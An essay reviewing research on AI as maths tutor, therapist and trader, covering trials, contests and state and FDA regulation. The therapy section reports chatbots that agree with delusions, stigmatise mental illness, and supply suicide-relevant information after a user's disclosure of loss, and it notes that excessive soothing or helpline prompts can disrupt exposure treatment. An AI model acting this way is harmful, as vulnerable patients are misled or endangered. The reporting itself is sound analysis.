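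In a study from England that was less favourable to AI, AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the AI tool struggled to give good feedback. The students were aged 16 and over and came from a single institution. According to 中国科学报's *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), AI may have helped students persist with hard problems, but human teachers were better at reducing stress.

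### When help reduces learning

The best-known warning about AI help comes from a trial in a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with only their usual materials. A second could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

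KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more of the practice problems than pupils without AI, and did no better or worse on the test.

Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The boy with the fractions could have got the practice question right by typing in his sum and copying down 5/6. He would not have found out what was wrong with 2/5, and would probably have made the same mistake in the test. GPT Tutor made copying harder, so pupils had to work out more for themselves. This removed the harm but added no measurable benefit, perhaps because the hints still spared pupils some of the thinking. With both tools, success in practice was a poor guide to what pupils had learned.

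GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one might not solve this problem, because pupils would have even less reason to work anything out if its answers were always right.

Even a tutor designed for a course can do harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. In autumn 2025 they randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the university's AI assistant to their courses. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD) and participation in the online course system by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, but this result was only weakly significant. Students may have asked the AI instead of doing the activities that would have taught them the material.

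Li and colleagues got the opposite result in a larger trial, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and maths. They encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as simulated clients to interview or coaches that asked questions, and randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. On exams taken without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.32 SD, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. Most instructors required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

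Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. This is plausible, but their control classes had no new AI, so the trial can't show that instructors' designs work better than a standard tutor. It also had too few classes to show which designs helped. The two university trials do show that different AI tutors can have different effects.

### Pupils who don't ask

Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a larger trial between April and July 2026, with 1,179 pupils at ten UK schools. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that pupils with a human or AI tutor got 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, against 43% after standard help. After ten weeks, though, neither kind of tutoring had raised scores on Star Maths, a broad standardised test. Pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower than the rest, probably because they covered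 less material in more depth.

This doesn't count against AI in particular, since the human tutors did no better. Pupils spent about half an hour a week on the platform, roughly five hours in total, and only some of that was tutoring. A broad test may not detect the effect of so little practice. But five hours is about as much extra tuition as many schools could manage, and parents would want to see some improvement from it.

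Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial, over two school years, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned whole grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Pupils used it in remedial maths sessions they already had to attend, while the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. The Khanmigo group gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than the others over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

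The message records suggest this was because pupils seldom used the tutor. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported that some pupils tried to get it to give them the answer. The pupils were probably benefiting from the practice rather than the tutor. The programme may still be good value at about $15 per pupil per year, since intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

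Many pupils also find it hard to ask about what confuses them. A human tutor can see a blank page and ask about it, but for most of the trial Khanmigo started only when a pupil clicked. Khan Academy has since redesigned it to start automatically during practice.

Younger children used AI even less. In a study of an AI reading tutor in two US school districts, pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, instead of the intended two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report. One of the researchers, quoted in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), said they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed" to tell whether the tutor worked. Children used it more when human tutors encouraged them, but their reading scores didn't improve.

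Teachers may have more success when they set the work themselves. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona district where teachers assigned problems on Goblins, a maths site whose AI tutor can speak through a cartoon version of the pupil's own teacher. Half of the 6,000 pupils met the low threshold of two solved problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used the site less or not at all. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the keener pupils may simply have been better at maths.

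### The rest of a teacher's job

No trial described here tested whether an AI could keep children working for a school year without an adult. Pupils using Khanmigo and those in Eedi's 2026 trial had a teacher or specialist in the room, and StudentBench's participants were adults who had signed up for a paid study. A pupil who doesn't want to learn maths can ignore a chatbot without consequences, but it's harder to ignore a teacher who will ask about the homework tomorrow and may ring his parents. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that human attention may be the key ingredient in personalised learning. If so, better explanations of maths won't do much for the pupils who most need help.

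Researchers have given even less attention to looking after children. A teacher may notice that a usually cheerful child has stopped talking to her friends, or has a bruise that she won't explain. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools, and those 20 largely left out effects on children's social and emotional development. The trials that the EEF, an English education charity, has announced for 2027 will test homework, revision and biology lessons, and the longest intervention with a stated length is six weeks.

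AI can also help with the work teachers do away from pupils, but the evidence is mixed. Fesler and colleagues report that teachers who used AI to prepare lessons saved time without lowering lesson quality. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft paper, describes a less encouraging 2025 trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey. One of the trial's researchers told FutureEd, a think tank, that teachers may have used AI to generate materials with very little input of their own, much as pupils use it to generate answers, and that the results weren't good enough.

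Even if an AI taught perfectly, a school would still need adults to supervise the children, though those adults might not need to know any maths. Using AI to teach and less qualified staff to supervise might save a lot of money, but none of these trials compared that arrangement with an ordinary class taught by a qualified teacher.

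## Psychotherapy

Psychotherapy treats mental illness and distress mainly through conversation. Like teaching, it aims at a lasting change in another person, so a pleasant session is little evidence that the treatment is working. A therapist's mistakes can also put a patient's life at risk.

### What therapists do

Suppose a 29-year-old woman asks for help because she can't speak in meetings. Her therapist begins with an assessment, asking when the fear started, what she avoids and whether she drinks to get through parties. She may have social anxiety disorder, a strong fear of being judged, but she could also be depressed or have a manager who bullies her. He asks about suicidal thoughts too, because patients often don't mention them unless asked.

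The therapist and his client then agree on goals. "Feeling more confident" is hard to check, so they might settle on her asking one question at every Monday meeting. To help her do this, he could use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. She predicts that her colleagues will laugh if she speaks. Her homework is to ask a question anyway and write down what happens. If she comes back without having done it, he has to work out whether she was busy, frightened or unconvinced, since each calls for a different next step.

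The therapist tracks his client's progress with a questionnaire such as the Social Phobia Inventory, which runs from 0 to 68. If her score hasn't moved after six weeks, he should probably change something about the treatment. If she says she has thought of killing herself, he asks whether she has a plan, agrees with her on how to stay safe, and may have to call her family or get her into hospital.

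All of this depends on the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on goals and how to reach them. A good alliance has to survive disagreement, because the therapist will sometimes tell the patient she's wrong.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list, drawn from ten clinical guidelines and manuals. The list includes several tasks done outside the conversation, such as managing medication and helping a patient with housing or work.

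### Method and relationship

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the method of therapy or the relationship with the therapist helps patients more. When researchers compare two established therapies for depression, they usually find little difference, which suggests that the therapies work largely through what they share. Method seems to matter more for phobias and obsessive-compulsive disorder, where effective treatment usually involves patients facing what they fear.

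The alliance between patient and therapist is one feature that therapies share. Across several hundred studies, its correlation with outcome is about 0.28, so differences in alliance are associated with about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in how well patients do. Even that may overstate its effect, since patients who are getting better have a reason to like their therapist. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites studies that followed patients from session to session and found that alliance and improvement influence each other. In the paper's own trial, patients whose alliance was one standard deviation higher had later anxiety scores only about 0.07 standard deviations lower.

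A therapeutic method can also work with very little relationship between patient and therapist. In guided internet CBT, patients work through written modules and a therapist sends short comments, typically once a week. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the treatment did as well as face-to-face therapy for a wide range of disorders. So an AI that delivered CBT competently could probably help some people even if they felt no bond with it.

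### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapist, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, in March 2025. They recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, a smartphone chatbot that the team had trained on CBT dialogues written by experts, and the rest went on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. On average they sent 260 messages and spent 6.2 hours with it, about as long as seven ordinary sessions.

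Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list on all three conditions, after both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average fall of 51% in depression symptoms. Therabot doesn't account for all of that fall, because people on the waiting list also improved. By week eight, depression scores had fallen by about 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points on the waiting list, on a scale of 0 to 27.

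Users rated their alliance with Therabot at 3.59 out of 5, similar to what outpatients report with human therapists. They were less sure that it resembled a real therapist, rating the resemblance at 4.9 out of 7.

Moore and colleagues point out that the Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, that a second model looked for signs of crisis, and that clinicians read every message Therabot sent. If a user seemed to be in danger, the app showed a button for emergency lines and a member of staff called or texted, according to Crisis Now. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. This was about one intervention for every four users. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need roughly 260,000 interventions over a similar period, and the trial can't show what would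 have happened without them.

### What a waiting list can and can't show

A waiting list controls for the recovery that would have happened anyway. People tend to join trials when they feel worst, so many of them improve even without treatment. A waiting list doesn't control for attention, the expectation of getting better, or the benefit of doing anything structured. A treatment that beats a waiting list may therefore still be much worse than a therapist.

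Hlynsson and colleagues gave 220 Swedish adults with social anxiety a nine-week online CBT course and put 43 more on a waiting list. Those who got the course ended 13.6 points lower on the Social Phobia Inventory, an effect size of 1.23. One of the treated groups had only the written modules, with no feedback, and did about as well as the others, ending at 24.4 points against their 26.2. A self-help course can therefore beat a waiting list by a wide margin with no therapist of any kind. However, only 20 of the 44 people in that group filled in the final questionnaire, and they may have been the ones the course suited.

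Not every AI therapy has clearly outperformed even a waiting list. *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial with 102 socially anxious adults, compared two AI therapies on smartphones with a waiting list. One used CBT and the other a psychodynamic approach, which looks for the roots of a problem in past relationships and inner conflicts. Over four weeks, symptoms fell by 0.72 standard deviations with CBT, 0.79 with the psychodynamic therapy and 0.54 on the waiting list. Neither therapy was significantly better than waiting at that point, but the psychodynamic one was a month later.

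This makes studies with no control group hard to interpret. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 users of a chatbot from Slingshot AI, a company with ties to the study. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, but the study can't show how much it would have fallen among people on a waiting list. The average also includes the 57% of users who didn't respond. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) covers a review that found modest reductions in depression across trials of generative AI, but the trials were too weak to show whether the AI had caused them.

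### AI feedback against human feedback

The Swedish trial is also the closest thing to a direct comparison with human therapists. Four of its groups, 176 people in all, received written comments on their homework. A human wrote the comments for half of them, and an OpenAI model (o4 at first, then GPT-5.1) wrote them for the other half. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent and never changed one.

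The researchers decided in advance to count the AI as no worse than the humans if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 3.3 points. They estimated that people with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse off, with a plausible range from 3.6 points better to 5.9 worse. So the trial didn't show whether the AI was as good as the humans or worse. It recruited 263 of a planned 480 people, and nearly half of those getting feedback gave no final score. The researchers estimated about a 79% chance that the true difference is too small to matter, a 17% chance that the AI is meaningfully worse and a 4% chance that it's better.

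I'd be wrong to call this a contest between an AI and a therapist, though.

The AI wrote comments that take a human about 20 minutes per patient each week. It didn't assess anyone, set goals or deal with an emergency, and the trial excluded people at significant risk of suicide. Ten of the 13 human therapists were students in their last term of clinical training. Neither the AI's comments nor the therapists' clearly improved on the modules alone, so the two may have performed equally mainly because neither had much effect.

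Ratings of whole sessions test more of a therapist's job, but they conflict. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored chatbots on a scale made for human therapists. The chatbots did well on empathy but worse at adapting CBT techniques to the individual client. By contrast, an earlier study cited by Moore and colleagues found that AI kept closer to CBT guidelines than human peer counsellors did but showed less empathy. The studies used different human comparison groups, which may explain some of the disagreement.

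### Unsafe replies

Moore and colleagues ran two experiments on models including OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. In the first, they adapted questions from a US survey on stigma. The survey describes a person with a mental illness and asks, for example, whether the respondent would want to work closely with them. The models showed stigma, with more towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression.

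The second experiment tested replies to people with symptoms such as delusions, suicidal thoughts and mania. When a client mentioned being dead as a plain fact, some models accepted this. When a client reported a painful loss and then asked for information that could help in a suicide attempt, some chatbots expressed sympathy and supplied the information. A therapist would have connected the loss to the request. Moore and colleagues had included the guidelines' advice in the models' instructions to get the best performance possible, but larger and newer models still failed.

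They think sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, probably caused the replies to delusions. Sycophancy is a worse fault in therapy than in most other work. If the woman who can't speak in meetings says that all her colleagues despise her, a chatbot that agrees and suggests staying at home will make her feel understood but leave her more afraid.

Too much caution can also do harm. A patient facing a feared memory or situation has to stay with the distress for a while, so a chatbot that keeps soothing her or offering a helpline number would interrupt the treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) makes the general claim in its title.

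Newer models have probably improved. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence. The company ran this evaluation itself, and a reduction of about half still leaves many bad answers. An independent rerun of Moore and colleagues' experiments on the models of late 2026 would be more informative than either OpenAI's evaluation or the original experiments.

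It's also unclear how often such replies hurt anyone. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers that listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but couldn't determine how common the effects of sycophancy or invented facts were. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of US adults with mental health conditions in which almost half had used language models for support. More than half of those users found it helpful, and 9% had received a dismissive, incorrect or offensive reply. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

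### Whether care needs a person

Better models might fix all of these failures and still not satisfy Moore and colleagues, who argue that an alliance requires human characteristics such as an identity and a stake in what happens. A therapist chooses to spend some of his limited time on the patient, can be hurt by what she says, and is accountable for his advice. When the socially anxious woman confides in a person who could think badly of her and finds that he doesn't, she also gets some evidence about what her colleagues will think. A chatbot's acceptance is much weaker evidence.

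The reply is that patients can't observe their therapists' inner lives either. Some therapists are bored, and their patients may recover anyway. If patients recover just as well with a machine, the therapist's inner life isn't what cures them. The economist Pascual Restrepo goes further and argues that enough computing capacity could outweigh the human touch. Many people also have no therapist. Moore and colleagues report that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. For the rest, being on a waiting list is a fair comparison, and people who used Therabot did better than those on one.

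Hlynsson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of human attention from the effect of believing one is receiving it. They misinformed half of the people in each feedback group about whether a human or an AI was writing to them. Neither the real source nor the stated one made a detectable difference to symptoms or to the alliance. But the deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human), people who had been told that a human was writing to them averaged 46.5. A weekly written comment also isn't much of a relationship, so the result is little evidence against the view that care requires a person.

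The case for judging by outcomes looks stronger for mild and moderate symptoms, because most patients come for relief and don't seem to need a bond with a human to get it. The trials provide very little evidence about people who are suicidal or psychotic, since they mostly excluded them. Those patients need somebody who can decide to break confidentiality and get them to hospital, and in the Therabot trial staff were still responsible for this.

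### What the law allows

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which became law on 1 August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the patient's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or draw up treatment plans that they haven't reviewed. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The act seems to rule out a commercial Therabot, but it's less clear whether it allows AI comments that a psychologist approves, as in Sweden.

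The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and patients can still talk to a general chatbot on their own. The act's definition of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so a psychologist faces more liability than a psychiatrist for using the same tool with the same patient, as Aldhalimi (2026) notes in *Governing AI for Mental Health*.

By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois. "Ban" is too strong for Tennessee, whose law only stops AI systems from posing as qualified professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Rhode Island's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI, but restricts their advertising and bans the sale of users'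 identifiable health data. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI psychotherapy (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). Some of these laws may not last, because a December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws that impede federal priorities.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that claims to treat an illness. When its advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none of this kind, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). By late September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 devices and still included none, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), which was written for the maker of a mental health app.

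In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, and it had received hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the agency is considering making some devices demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do. A serious test of a therapy chatbot would have to include patients in crisis, whom the trials have mostly excluded.

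Such a test would apply only to products that claim to treat an illness. The FDA's wellness policy lets an app avoid review if it offers help with stress, but not if it offers to treat an anxiety disorder. Slingshot's representative told the FDA's advisers that its app, Ash, was a low-risk wellness product whose users are told it can't diagnose them. Yet Slingshot enrolled people with at least moderate depression or anxiety in its pilot. The woman who can't speak in meetings could also download a wellness app without knowing that she has a disorder.

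## Trading in financial markets

A trader buys and sells shares, bonds, currencies or contracts whose value depends on them, to make a profit. Her results are easier to measure than a therapist's, because her account balance shows her gains and losses, but they are harder to interpret. A good year may be luck, and a trader who reasons correctly earns nothing if prices already reflect her conclusion.

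### What a trader does

Suppose a trader at an investment fund follows a company that makes hospital pumps. She studies its accounts, its rivals' accounts and hospitals' spending plans, and forecasts that its next results will be better than other investors expect. She has to compare her forecast with their expectations because the share price will already have risen if everyone expects good results.

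Next she decides how much to bet. A standard guide is the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, the formula is

stake (as a share of wealth) = 2 × (chance of winning) − 1

A trader with a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet should stake 20% of her wealth each time. Her wealth will then typically grow by about 2% per bet. If she stakes 40%, it will typically stay roughly the same. If she stakes 60%, it will typically shrink by about 8% per bet, although every bet is in her favour.

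To execute the trade, she splits a large order into small ones, since one big purchase would push up the price she pays. She manages risk by checking that her other holdings don't depend on the same hospital budgets, and by deciding in advance when to give up on the trade. She also can't legally trade on results that a friend at the pump maker tells her early, or place orders she means to cancel just to mislead other traders.

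The trading firm Optiver gave language models the exam it sets its interns. Its *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports that the latest models can price simple scenarios, reason through rules and outline basic strategies. But many AI investing systems only judge whether news is good or bad. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a complete strategy also needs realistic position sizes, rules for timing and risk, and an allowance for trading costs.

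### Why a skill that everyone can buy stops paying

Traders are trying to beat each other, so they wouldn't all get richer if they all bought the same excellent AI. If every translation agency bought one, all their clients would still get better translations.

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe argued that active investors earn less on average than passive investors after costs. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, as an index fund does, and active investors hold anything else. If the market returns 10% in a year, passive investors earn 10% before costs. Active investors together own the rest of the market in the same proportions, so their average dollar also earns 10%. If active management costs 1% a year and an index fund costs 0.1%, active investors average 9% and passive investors 9.9%. Haghani, Ragulin and White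 call this perhaps the strongest argument yet made for index investing in *Sharpe's Arithmetic and the Risk Matters Hypothesis* (2023).

The sums don't depend on how clever anybody is. An AI that doubled every active trader's skill would leave their average where it was. (They aren't quite exact, because index funds have to trade when companies issue shares or join the index.)

"Human level" is an odd standard for trading because most actively managed funds do worse than the market, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). A program that bought an index fund and held it would therefore beat most professional fund managers.

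*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, a 1980 paper by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, shows why research must be worthwhile for some people, even though Sharpe's argument might suggest that nobody should bother with it. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it. If gathering it costs money, people would then stop, and prices would no longer reflect the information. So prices have to stay slightly wrong, by enough to pay the people who correct them, which Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

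Suppose mistakes in the pump maker's share price are worth $1 million a year to the traders who spot them, and the research costs each trader $50,000 a year. About 20 traders can split the $1 million before one more would lose money by joining. If AI cuts the research cost to $1,000, more traders join until each one's share falls to about $1,000. The total would also shrink, because their trading corrects the price. If only one trader had the AI, that trader could earn far more until the others caught up.

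### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, is a trader's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of her yearly returns. A passive portfolio is a better comparison than a safe investment for judging skill. Sharpe recommended choosing the passive portfolio before the test begins, in a passage quoted in Wealth Teams' *From the Archives*.

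The t-statistic measures how far an average is from zero, compared with the error that chance would produce. That error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years, so

t = average return ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √years) = Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2, which a trader with no skill would reach by luck about one time in 40. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 2 after 16 years, since 0.5 × √16 = 2, so she has only about an even chance of reaching that threshold by then.

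| Length of test | Yearly Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 10 |
| One month | 7 |
| One year | 2 |
| Four years | 1 |
| 16 years | 0.5 |

A two-week contest can therefore identify skill only in traders so good that almost none exist. It can still expose reckless traders, because they can lose large amounts quickly. Choosing the winner afterwards makes luck an even more likely explanation, since one in 40 traders with no skill should pass the test by chance.

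### Trading on headlines

The best-known evidence that AI can predict share prices is Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). They gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. A portfolio based on its answers matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but nobody could have traded on that reaction because prices had already moved.

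Prices then drifted in the same direction for another day or two. Buying companies with good overnight news and betting against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. Over about 2.6 years, that gives a t-statistic of 4.8, so the returns are very unlikely to be due to luck.

Trading costs are a bigger problem. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the cost of buying and then selling at 0.1% to 0.2%. This strategy buys and sells both halves of its portfolio every day, so daily costs of 0.2% to 0.4% could take most or all of the profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang accept that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit it.

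The Sharpe ratio also fell, from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. By Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, it should fall as more people use the same tool, and Lopez-Lira and Tang expect language models to have a distinct effect on markets because so many people got access to them at once. But the first and last periods are short, and by the formula above the drop between them is about 2.1 standard errors, barely past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

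*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) replicated the main finding with a different model and Bloomberg headlines, though the headlines came from years whose events the model may have memorized in training. When a headline's score was one standard deviation better, the predicted next-day return was 0.127 percentage points higher, only about 3% of the standard deviation of returns.

### Backtests that leak the future

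A backtest runs a strategy on past prices, so a model can easily end up recalling what happened instead of forecasting it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer.

News can also leak future information into a backtest. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline published at 4:05 p.m. is paired with that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a company's stock after good news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when it could trade only after publication.

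Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that still exist. Wang's own list of 56 large companies returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500, because the list consists of companies that are large today.

Li and colleagues reran two AI systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on up to twenty years of US data that included companies later removed from the stock exchange. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. The AI strategies were too cautious when the market rose and too bold when it fell. They did this badly even though the underlying models had probably been trained on text about most of those years. *Toward Reliable Evaluation* reports that FinMem's original 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss over a slightly different period with costs included.

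Wang's test, published in November 2026, avoids most of these problems. Six models traded through the 2020 crash, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026, and saw each headline only after the minute it was published. Wang then estimated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned just by holding the market and common types of share.

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, but that alone proves little because each run covered about a year. The average alpha is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a plausible range from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades did no better than trades in random companies from the same sector. The agents bought shares in companies with good news, but two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines. A textbook trend-following rule made more money than every agent in both 2020 and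 2026.

The agents were better at carrying out instructions than at choosing stocks. When Wang told one to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it cut the proportion of its portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points. Wang used small and mid-size models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might choose stocks better.

### Contests with real money

Models trading in a live contest can't have seen the coming prices in their training data. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models received prices and other market data but no news. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes one trade by Claude. With about $10,300 in its account, Claude used leverage, in effect borrowed money, to take a $67,000 position in bitcoin. It set in advance the prices at which it would take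 its profit or cut its loss, kept to that plan through 443 checks over nearly 16 hours, and made about $1,800. A 1.5% fall in bitcoin would have cost it a tenth of the account.

Claude's account had reached about $12,300 by then. Two weeks later it finished with $5,799, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Alibaba's Qwen won with $12,231, DeepSeek made a small profit, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a slightly larger loss for GPT-5. The contest shows that several models bet far too much, but it can't establish that Qwen was skilled.

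Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor reports that the models lost about a third of their capital and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Qwen made 1,418 trades in a contest where the best performer, Grok 4.20, made 158. The same story cites a blogger who followed 11 AI trading arenas. The median model made money in only two of them. Each arena had at least one profitable model, but eight models trading at random, with even odds of a profit, would produce at least one 99.6% of the time.

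Other results fit this pattern. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a live test called DeepFund, in which one of nine models made money over 24 trading days while the US market fell 6.9%. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a longer test on Chinese shares with the companies' identities hidden. From January 2024 to April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85% and Kimi lost 24%, while the index gained 37%. Luck and different levels of risk would produce a spread that wide, with the winner known only afterwards.

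Public tests may also miss the best systems, because a fund that found a profitable method would have every reason to hide it, as the investor Alexander Izydorczyk argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*. *OpenAI, Claude и Gemini уступили специализированной модели в финансовом анализе* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports an announcement by the hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines that an open model with extra training had beaten the leading commercial models at financial analysis. Good analysis isn't the same as profitable trading, though, and Bridgewater would be unlikely to advertise a model that traded profitably.

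### Good forecasts and bad bets

AI does better on tests of forecasting alone. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks models and people for the probabilities of future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101. Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

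ThinkAdvisor reports that in another forecasting test, in late 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of company earnings estimates 68% of the time. About three-quarters of large US companies usually beat analysts' estimates, so if ChatGPT was predicting whether companies would beat them, always answering yes might have done better.

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) tested forecasting and bet sizing together. The investment firm showed four models front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* from 15 days between 2008 and 2022, with the market moves removed, and let them bet on US shares and government bonds as if it were the day before publication. Claude got the direction right 61% of the time and ChatGPT 54%, about as well as five very successful professional traders. Some of this accuracy could come from memory, since the days fall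 within the models' training data. Elm Wealth told the models to reason without market data and monitored the reasoning of all but Grok, but what a model remembers may influence its bets without appearing in its reasoning.

The sizing was much worse. The models' average bets on shares were 7 to 12 times their wealth, and at 12 times a move of just over 8% in the wrong direction wipes out everything. Gemini's average daily return was 1%, yet it lost half its money, because wealth compounds at roughly

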